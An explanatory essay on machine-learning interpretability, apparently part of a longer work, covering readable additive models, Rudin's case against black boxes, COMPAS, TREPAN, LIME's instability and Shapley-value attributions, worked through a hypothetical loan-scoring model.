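Asthma has its own term in the model, which lowers the predicted risk, as in the 1990s. A doctor can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also predicts lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognised either pattern, so their worry about undiscovered problems was justified.

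Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole error, because the other 55 terms, including the one for wheezing, stay the same and may also reflect some of the benefit of intensive care. A doctor who redraws the term instead can't determine from the data how high it should be, because the data contain few if any asthmatic patients who went without the extra care.

A network's developers could also have found the asthma effect by switching that feature on and off and comparing the predicted risks. They could have tested each of the 46 features this way, and methods that do so systematically are now routine. This weakens the case against the network a little. But each result depends on the values of the other features, which have too many combinations to test, whereas the additive model consists entirely of 56 terms that can each be inspected.

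### Rudin's argument

Rudin, who had built readable models for New York's manholes, generalised the point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues that people making high-stakes decisions should choose interpretable models from the start.

She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that matches the model on 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a person who receives one explanation cannot tell which group it belongs to. Even a surrogate that matches every output can be unfaithful, because it may use different features.

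This argument is hard to dispute when people read a surrogate in place of the model, but it is weaker against narrower claims. The statement "giving this applicant the reference applicant's income would add 80 points" is exactly true of the loan model, though it leaves out almost everything else. Rudin would call that a summary of the model's predictions and reserve "explanation" for something that reflects the computation. The disagreement is partly about the word, but a lender who has to list principal reasons needs more than one true statement about the effect of changing one input.

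She then argues that black boxes often perform no better than simple models. She finds little difference between the two on well-prepared tabular data with meaningful features. In her manhole work, correcting the data improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm did. She is scathing about a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, because the chart isn't based on data.

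The pneumonia results support her on this point. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons in the first section are more mixed, because networks pretrained on tables led by a few points in one of them. If independent tests confirm that lead, there is a small trade-off on some tables rather than none.

Rudin's conclusion depends on a value judgement as well as evidence, because it assumes that being able to check a model matters more than any accuracy lost. There is no trade-off when the readable model is equally accurate, but when it is slightly less accurate, somebody has to weigh that known loss against errors that nobody has found yet, as the Pittsburgh team did. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problem may require a complete black box, but says she has not come across one.

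### COMPAS and the FICO challenge

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. She reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS.

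COMPAS also illustrates her point about unfaithful surrogates. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect after controlling for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model that misjudges their effect can attribute the difference to race. Her objection concerns how COMPAS calculates the score. A score that ignores race can still give Black defendants higher risks on average, and so can the three rules, but anyone can read and dispute the rules.

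Complexity also leads to more ordinary mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge is supposed to factor in, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

COMPAS is a limited test of her whole argument. Outsiders cannot read it because a company owns it, and they could not read a list of three rules either if it were secret. The comparison shows that the secrecy does not improve accuracy, but it does not show that the two models make the same predictions about individuals. Models with equal error rates can make different predictions about many people.

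The FICO challenge was a cleaner test of accuracy. In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit and invited researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University instead entered an interpretable model that combined small scorecards for groups of related features into one score. The team reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. However, the data suited her case, because credit bureaus had already condensed years of account history into features with plain meanings, and repayment is one of the noisy outcomes for which she expects simple models to be as accurate as complex ones.

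### Limits of readable models

Images and text do not have such features. A curve showing how risk varies with the brightness of one pixel would be easy to read but useless, since the same pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next. For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network itself, though this tells a reader much less than 56 curves do.

People can also misread a readable model. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causal, because adding or removing a feature and refitting would change the curves of other features correlated with it. The curve for heart rate shows high risk at very low and very high rates but nothing informative between 40 and 120. Someone had to look at the data to find out that this was because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91 per cent of the patients had a zero.

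Expert review can also miss errors. Doctors noticed the asthma result because it contradicted what they knew, but they would probably accept a curve that was wrong in the direction they expected. Experiments with users have found that being able to see how a simple model works can make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

Rudin worries most about a commercial obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that a judge can apply from memory, so it has little reason to look for them. She sees policy as the only way around this.

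## LIME and simpler models that imitate complex ones

A company with an unreadable model can keep it and fit a readable surrogate to its outputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) introduced TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network.

### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

TREPAN uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it would work on any other opaque model too. An ordinary tree program such as CART has a fixed set of training cases and runs short of them towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can invent new cases and get the network's prediction for each. It works as follows:

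1. Run the training cases through the network and record its predictions. The tree learns these predictions instead of the true outcomes.
2. Find the end point of the tree where another question could help most. The score of an end point $n$ is $\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$, the share of cases that arrive there times the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. Invent cases that would arrive at that end point, drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, and run them through the network. Continue until there are at least 1,000 cases.
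4. Choose the question that best separates the predicted classes. A question may combine several conditions, for example whether at least two of these hold: income below 35, debt ratio above 0.4, any late payments.
5. Stop splitting an end point once nearly all its cases get the same prediction, and stop the whole tree at 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. Two involve DNA, where the tasks are to find promoters, the sequences that switch genes on, and to find regions that code for proteins. The last column gives the accuracy of C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data.

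| Data set | Tree agrees with network | Network correct | TREPAN tree correct | C4.5 tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The imitations were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. A hospital could therefore discard the network and use the imitation tree itself, an option Rudin would like. It would lose about 3 points of accuracy on heart disease, but the explanation would be exact. If the hospital kept the network and used the tree to explain it, the explanation would be wrong for about 6 per cent of cases, or one in seven on the promoter data.

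### From the whole model to one case

These networks were small, with 13 to 64 features and a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Even so, Craven and Shavlik expected that in some domains only a very large tree would imitate a network closely, and such a tree is no easier to read than the network. Later networks computed more complicated functions. Many also used pixels, or lists of numbers standing for words, as features, and a reader would learn very little from even a short tree built on those.

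Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore gave up on imitating the whole model. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), imitates it only near the case that needs explaining. The idea is that a curved surface looks nearly flat from close up, so a weighted sum of a few features may be good enough there. LIME chooses the explanation

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\big].$$

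Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case, and $G$ is a family of readable models, usually linear ones. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; in practice it sets a limit of $K$ features. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the candidate $g$ matches the model on a set of altered cases $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

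Here $z'$ is the readable version of $z$, such as a list of which words are present. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original, as measured by the distance $D$. The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how fast it shrinks, and so how large the neighbourhood is.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Perturb the case. For text, delete random words. For a photograph, divide it into patches of similar pixels and grey some of them out. For a table, draw new values from distributions fitted to the training data.
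2. Query the model on each altered case and record its output.
3. Weight each altered case by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues first select $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those features by least squares.

LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered cases. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about 10 minutes for a single photograph. ContextCite, which traces a language model's output to its prompt, later reused much of LIME's procedure.

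### Newsgroup headers and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people catch models that get the right answers for bad reasons. One of their classifiers separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

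The team trained a second version after deleting many of these accidental clues. It scored lower on held-out posts (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 per cent), so anyone choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, were good at identifying the better classifier from explanations of both.

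For the best-known experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label an animal a wolf when the background was snowy. The team then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

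Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background.

The students also had a second chance to think about the same ten pictures, which may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it. A bigger problem is that the experiment had no sound classifier for comparison, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped students judge the classifier or would have made them more suspicious of any classifier. Reliance on snow is also an easy fault to recognise, while someone would need to know medicine to recognise the asthma effect in the pneumonia data as a fault.

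### The loan model in different neighbourhoods

In the loan model, the effect of debt depends on the number of late payments, and vice versa. A linear imitation has only one slope for each, so those slopes depend on where LIME takes its samples. Very close to the refused applicant (income 30, debt ratio 0.5, 2 late payments), the slope for debt is −200 − 100 × 2 = −400, and the slope for late payments is −30 − 100 × 0.5 = −80. Close to the reference applicant, who has a debt ratio of 0.3 and no late payments, the slopes are −200 and −60.

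The explanation for the same applicant can change with the width of the kernel. LIME for tables draws samples from the whole range of the training data and relies on the weights to make the fit local. As the kernel gets wider, the fit approaches the best linear fit to the model across all applicants. If the features vary independently around the averages used earlier (a debt ratio of 0.45 and 1 late payment), that fit has slopes of −300 for debt ratio and −75 for late payments.

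| Neighbourhood | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the refused applicant | 4 | −400 | −80 |
| Close to the reference applicant | 4 | −200 | −60 |
| All applicants | 4 | −300 | −75 |

These slopes are in different units, so LIME rescales each feature by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 for income, 0.15 for the debt ratio and 1 for late payments. In the narrow neighbourhood around the refused applicant, the rescaled slopes have sizes of 48, 60 and 80, and a lender reporting two reasons would list late payments and debt. In the widest neighbourhood the sizes are 48, 45 and 75, so the second reason becomes income, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

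Slopes also describe how the score responds to a change, whereas an adverse action notice concerns what lowered this applicant's score. Multiplying the slopes near the refused applicant by the gaps between the two applicants gives the "repairing" column from the first section, and doing the same with the slopes near the reference applicant gives the "worsening" column. Neither column adds up to the difference between the two scores, and LIME does not require its numbers to do so.

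Sarpong and Commey list the definition of "local" among the assumptions behind an attribution method. This definition affects LIME's output much as the baseline affects the output of other methods, but a user can overlook it more easily because the software supplies a default.

### Random samples and kernel widths

Each run of LIME draws new random samples, so two runs on the same case can produce different weights or select different features. *Green LIME* calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed running LIME several times and measuring how well the runs agree, using two indices. The first is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. The second tests whether the runs give the same feature statistically equal weights.

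The instability seems modest when the model has few features and LIME uses many samples. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020) found only small differences between repeated runs on a model of loan defaults. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the patches fixed. Across runs, the rankings of the ten most important patches had an average agreement score of 0.889, where 1 is perfect.

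Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the noise more closely. He used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data, with 12 features, 5,000 samples and five runs per person. The top three features typically stayed the same from run to run, but the weight for age varied about five times as much as with KernelSHAP, a related method based on Shapley values. Grouping ages into five or ten bands before giving them to the forest generally changed LIME's weight for age no more than rerunning LIME did. An auditor who compared one run before the grouping with one run after it therefore could not tell the effect from noise.

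A repeatable explanation does not necessarily fit the model well. Patel also reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear imitation reproduces. The median was 0.545, so for a typical person the imitation did not reproduce nearly half of the variation among the weighted samples, even though its top three features barely changed.

When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, nearly all the features came out about equally important. They attribute this to the distance measure. With so many features, every sample is about equally far from the case being explained, so the kernel can't separate nearby samples from distant ones. For lenders whose models use several hundred features, this is a more serious problem than the noise between runs.

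The kernel width can change an explanation even without sampling noise. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained one prediction made by a random forest trained on wine data. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and reducing it to 0.1 set every feature's weight to zero. A kernel that narrow puts almost all the weight on the original case, and a single point cannot determine a slope. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows mathematically that LIME's average weights for a linear model are proportional to the true slopes. It also shows that changing one of LIME's settings can make an important feature vanish from the explanation.

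### Proposed repairs

Some fixes to LIME choose the kernel width automatically. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue that a wide kernel gives stable weights but a poor fit, while a narrow one does the reverse. Their program takes a required $R^2$, such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. They demonstrated the trade-off on synthetic data with one feature. The wine results differ, because there the imitation failed at narrow widths. Part of the difference may come from LIME's default penalty on large weights, which dominates the fit when the kernel gives the samples little weight. Visani and colleagues recommend removing the penalty.

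Gaudel and colleagues instead draw samples close to the case and weight them equally. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the fitted coefficients approach the model's slopes. Those slopes are a clear target for a smooth model, but the output of a forest, or of the boosted trees that many lenders use, changes only at thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. For these models the neighbourhood has to be wide enough to cross some thresholds, and the model does not determine how wide.

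Other repairs address LIME's random sampling or its linear model. *BayLIME* (2020) combines the samples with prior knowledge about the weights. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the altered cases, so that each query yields more information. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the linear model with a nonlinear one and reports smaller errors than LIME on diabetes and wine data, with less variation across kernel widths. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a kind of decision tree that can follow more complicated boundaries. A more flexible imitation usually fits better, but it can lose some of the readability that was the reason for using an imitation.

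It is hard to say which repair works best. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogue nearly 50 variants and could find code for only about half. Many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, and the field has no agreed standard for evaluation. A lender would probably do more good by publishing the kernel width and the $R^2$ with each explanation than by adopting the newest variant.

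### Matching outputs and matching computation

TREPAN's agreement rates and LIME's $R^2$ measure how well an imitation matches a model's outputs, but not whether it computes them in the same way. Suppose one lender computes the loan score with the formula and another looks it up in a table of precomputed scores. Because the outputs are identical, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish the two programs, and LIME would give the same explanations for both, apart from sampling noise.

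This hardly matters to a refused applicant, because the same changes would raise the score in either system. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. The same issue arises with replacement models, which imitate a language model's internals.

An explanation should at least name the features that the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers simple enough to inspect, each using at most ten words for any product review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that the classifiers used. This measure, recall, does not penalise extra words. If a classifier used four words, an explanation that listed those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100 per cent.

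*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that LIME can give weight to features that played no part in a prediction. Its example is a model that switches between two formulas. A lender's model of this kind might score employees on income and debt, and self-employed people on turnover and years in business. When LIME explains an employee's score, some of the altered cases it generates are self-employed, so turnover can get a weight. That weight is defensible as a description of how the model treats similar applicants, because turnover would matter if the applicant became self-employed. But turnover would be a false reason for refusing the employee, and Regulation B requires lenders to give factors they actually scored.

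Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping cases for which the same features matter. They measure how much worse a model predicts each case without each feature, group cases with similar results, and use each group's average results to explain every case in it. This avoids LIME's random neighbourhoods, but all cases in a group get the same explanation. The method also measures how useful a feature is for predicting real outcomes, which can differ from the feature's effect on one applicant's score.

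All of these failures can happen to someone using LIME in good faith. Patel notes that such explanations can also be made to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

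## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

Unlike LIME's numbers, Shapley values always add up to the gap between the refused applicant's score and the reference applicant's. They also follow a fixed rule for dividing the 40 points lost jointly to debt and late payments. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1951 to solve a problem in game theory: how to fairly share a sum that several players earn together.

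### Averaging over every order

Imagine the players joining a team one at a time, each taking the amount by which the team's earnings rise at that moment. What a player takes depends on who joined earlier, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, where $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ would earn on its own, the share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

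The bracket is what player $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. No other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
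- Additivity: when the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

In the loan model, the features are the players. Features in the group take the refused applicant's values, and the others keep the reference applicant's.

| Features at the refused applicant's values | Score | Change from 640 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 0 |
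| Income | 560 | −80 |
| Debt ratio | 600 | −40 |
| Late payments | 520 | −120 |
| Income and debt ratio | 520 | −120 |
| Income and late payments | 440 | −200 |
| Debt ratio and late payments | 440 | −200 |
| All three | 360 | −280 |

Three features can change in six orders. Changing income lowers the score by 80 points in all of them. Changing debt lowers it by 40 points in the three orders where debt changes before late payments and by 80 in the other three, an average of 60. Changing late payments lowers it by 120 points in three orders and by 160 in the other three, an average of 140. The Shapley values are −80 for income, −60 for debt and −140 for late payments, and they sum to −280. The symmetry property divides the joint 40 points evenly between debt and late payments, but the lender's formula does not require an even split.

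A lender giving two reasons would list late payments and income, and an applicant who fixed both would score exactly 600. That is partly luck, because Shapley values do not predict the effect of any single change. Clearing the late payments alone would gain 160 points, not the 140 attributed to them, and lowering the debt ratio to 0.3 would gain 80, not 60.

### From retraining to SHAP

By 2001, statisticians were using Shapley values to divide a regression model's overall fit among its features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces the later move to single predictions. In 2009, Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a co-author retrained the model on every subset of the features and compared the resulting predictions. That takes 8 models for three features and 1,024 for ten. In 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a single model. When a feature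 was absent, they averaged the model's output over values the feature might have taken, and they estimated the Shapley values from a random sample instead of working through every subset.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its usual name, SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce a base value plus one number per feature. To find the best such numbers, they set three requirements. The base value and the feature numbers must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. According to their theorem, only Shapley values meet all three requirements, so LIME must violate at least one.

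The theorem needs a fourth property, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had believed followed from the other three. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a rule that always changes the features in one fixed order also has those three properties. For the refused applicant, changing income first, then debt, then late payments gives −80, −40 and −160, which also sum to −280. Requiring symmetry rules out this method.

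They also compared SHAP with people's own judgments. In one task, 30 participants divided up a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. In another, 52 participants divided a $5 prize that three men had won because of their best player's score. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. But dividing a prize is the problem Shapley values were designed to solve, and agreement with people measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The sickness score shows the difference. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, although curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

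### The cost, and KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Thirty features have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values by regression. It follows LIME's procedure of switching features off and fitting a weighted sum to the results, but replaces LIME's kernel with

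$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

With these weights and no penalty for complexity, the regression on all subsets gives the exact Shapley values. The weights are largest for subsets with only one feature present or only one absent. With ten features, each of these subsets has a weight of 0.1, about 70 times the weight of a subset with five features. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the Shapley values to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two subsets.

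The loan model is small enough to check this by hand. Its six intermediate subsets all have the same weight. Debt lowers the score by 40 points when it changes first and by 80 when it changes last, and the least-squares fit attributes a 60-point drop to debt, midway between the two.

With more features, KernelSHAP runs the model on a random sample of subsets, so its numbers vary when the calculation is repeated. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than the earlier sampling method to reach the same accuracy. It still needs many runs for every explanation, which is a burden for a lender with thousands of refusals to explain.

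### Exact values for trees

Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee published TreeSHAP in 2018, which removes the need for sampling with decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. To handle an absent feature, TreeSHAP uses the number of training cases that reached each end point of the tree, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020).

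Take a tree that first asks whether the applicant has any late payments. If not, the score is 640. If so, it asks whether the debt ratio is above 0.4, and gives 400 if it is and 520 if it is not. Suppose that 60 per cent of the training cases had no late payments and that the rest divided evenly on debt. For an applicant with late payments and high debt, the values are:

- With neither feature known, the average score is 0.6 × 640 + 0.2 × 520 + 0.2 × 400 = 568.
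- With only late payments known, the case goes down the second branch and then splits evenly, for 460.
- With only debt known, 60 per cent of the case goes to 640 and 40 per cent to 400, for 544.
- With both known, the score is 400.

Averaging the two orders gives −126 for late payments and −42 for debt, which together account for the fall from 568 to 400. Each path through a tree involves only a few features, so TreeSHAP can handle all the subsets together. Its running time therefore grows with the size of the trees instead of doubling with each feature. A boosted model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so by additivity each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values in the individual trees.

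This suited lenders and other businesses that already ran boosted trees, because they could keep their models and explain every output. The same applicant always gets the same values, which is useful for a firm that may have to defend them to an examiner. Sorting the negative values gives a list of candidate reasons for an adverse action notice.

However, the values are exact only for TreeSHAP's way of filling in absent features. In the example, the figure of 544 rests on the assumption that people with high debt pay late as often as everyone else. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumption unclear and asked Lundberg, who told them that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". The values can therefore depend on the order in which the tree tests the features. Suppose a quarter of the people without late payments have high debt. A tree that tests debt before late payments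 can give every applicant the same score as before, but the values become about −96 for late payments and −72 for debt.

### What a missing feature stands for

Shapley's uniqueness result assumes that the earnings of every group are known. A model supplies only the value for the full group, because it cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to define the values for the smaller groups. The loan calculation above defined them using one reference applicant. When the baseline is a whole population, there are two main ways to average over it, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

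The simplest example of the disagreement is a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, in data where $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. Suppose both features average 0 across the population and equal 1 in the case to be explained. One method draws the missing feature from the whole population, regardless of the known feature's value, which breaks the correlation between them. The other method preserves the correlation by drawing only from cases that match the known feature.

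| Features known | Value if the correlation is broken | Value if it is respected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for $x_1$** | 1 | ½ |
| **Credit for $x_2$** | 0 | ½ |

Both columns of credits are correct Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the second method, but KernelSHAP computes the first. They presented the first as an approximation that holds when features are independent.

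Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish observing a value from setting it. Someone who observes $x_2 = 1$ learns that $x_1$ is also 1, but typing a 1 into the program's second input changes no other input, and the output stays the same. The inputs cause the output in this mechanical sense regardless of what causes what among real borrowers, so the analyst doesn't need a theory of those real-world causes. They wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by accounting for correlations more accurately, and they report that the SHAP software's tree method has since changed in line with their view.

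They also ran simulations on linear models, in which breaking the correlation gave much smaller errors. Those simulations cannot settle the argument, because they define a feature's true credit as its weight times the feature's distance from its average. This definition gives zero credit to any feature the model ignores, and the dispute is about whether such features should get credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion about correlations. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Shapley values that respected the correlations in the data also gave credit to the other seven. After a tiny amount of noise was added to the data, no two patients shared a value for any feature. Any one feature then identified the patient, so all ten received identical credit. An analyst can avoid this by treating nearby values as equal,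 but must decide how close the values have to be.

They prefer a single baseline, as in the loan calculation. It lets the analyst choose a comparison that suits the reader, for example by giving the reference applicant the same age as the real one, so that the method attributes nothing to age. They prove that this version is the only one that satisfies a longer list of properties. They also prove that if one of those properties is replaced, the only method that satisfies the list is Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The two methods agree on the loan model but can differ on others, so a proof of uniqueness supports a method only to the extent that there are good reasons for choosing its particular list of properties.

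Kumar and colleagues think both treatments of correlation fail. Respecting the correlation makes each input's share depend on how many columns the data have. Suppose the lender's file records late payments twice, from two credit bureaus that always agree, so that knowing one entry means knowing the other. In two-thirds of the orders, debt now changes after at least one of the two entries, so its share rises from 60 to about 67 points. Each late-payment entry also gets about 67. Income, still at 80, becomes the first reason on the list, although no applicant's score has changed.

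Breaking the correlation avoids this but feeds the model impossible cases, the fault that Hooker and Mentch found in permutation importance. If the loan model stored the product of debt and late payments as a fourth column, SHAP would run the model on applicants whose value in that column contradicted their debt and late payments. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 2020 showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real applicants but behaves harmlessly on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

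I would not be surprised to see lenders use both treatments, since they answer different questions.

Regulation B requires a lender's notice to list factors the lender actually scored. This favours breaking the correlation, because respecting it can put a feature the model never uses on the notice. An auditor looking for discrimination may prefer to respect the correlation, because if postcode tracks race closely and the model uses postcode, doing so gives race some of the credit, which is a useful warning.

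Later work often uses knowledge of causes. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal that drops symmetry and counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that merely copies another gets no credit. They object that the result depends heavily on what the analyst claims to know. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measures of importance for several features need causal context.

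### Relevant features with a value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticize exact Shapley values even when features are independent. Their argument starts from a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the output, and irrelevant otherwise.

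One of their examples has four yes-or-no features with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the output is 0. Fixing the first two features guarantees that output, and so does fixing the second and fourth. The third feature is in neither set, so it is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.083, while the fourth feature, which is relevant, has a value of exactly zero. The fourth feature's value is zero because learning it raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it by the same amount in others.

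*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported such cases among small functions. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for any number of features above two or three. The proof does not establish how often they occur in models trained on real data.

The examples count against Shapley values only if an explanation should measure relevance in this sense. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had treated the two approaches as equally valid. Minimal sets identify the features that suffice for this one output, while Shapley values average a feature's importance over a neighbourhood of the case. The third feature's credit is meaningful on the second reading, because when only the first and fourth features are known, learning the third raises the chance of an output of 1 from a quarter to a half. Still, a feature with a Shapley value of zero can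 have played a part in the output, as the fourth feature did.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) examines whether a user can learn from attributions how the model would respond to a change in one feature, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, or change it at all.

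An input can have the same Shapley value in two models that respond differently when that input changes. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone. In one model, the score rises steadily from 560 points at an income of 30 to 640 at an income of 50. A second model gives the same scores at those two incomes, but its score dips just above 30 before climbing. For an applicant with an income of 30, measured against a baseline of 50, income has a Shapley value of −80 in both models, because it is the only input and must account for the whole difference in score. Raising that applicant's income to 31 would increase the score under the first model and lower it under the second.

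The theorem generalises this example. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the numbers sum to the gap from the baseline, and linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. It makes two further assumptions:

1. The feature varies continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
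2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution whatever, some model in the class has both. A user who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell a rising model from a falling one. For any test based on the attribution alone,

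$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly finding it absent. Tossing a coin achieves one half on each, and no such test can improve on that trade-off.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a family of one-feature polynomials too simple for the theorem to cover, the attribution had the wrong sign in between 25 and 50 per cent of models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular (one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients,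 which measure slopes near the case, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

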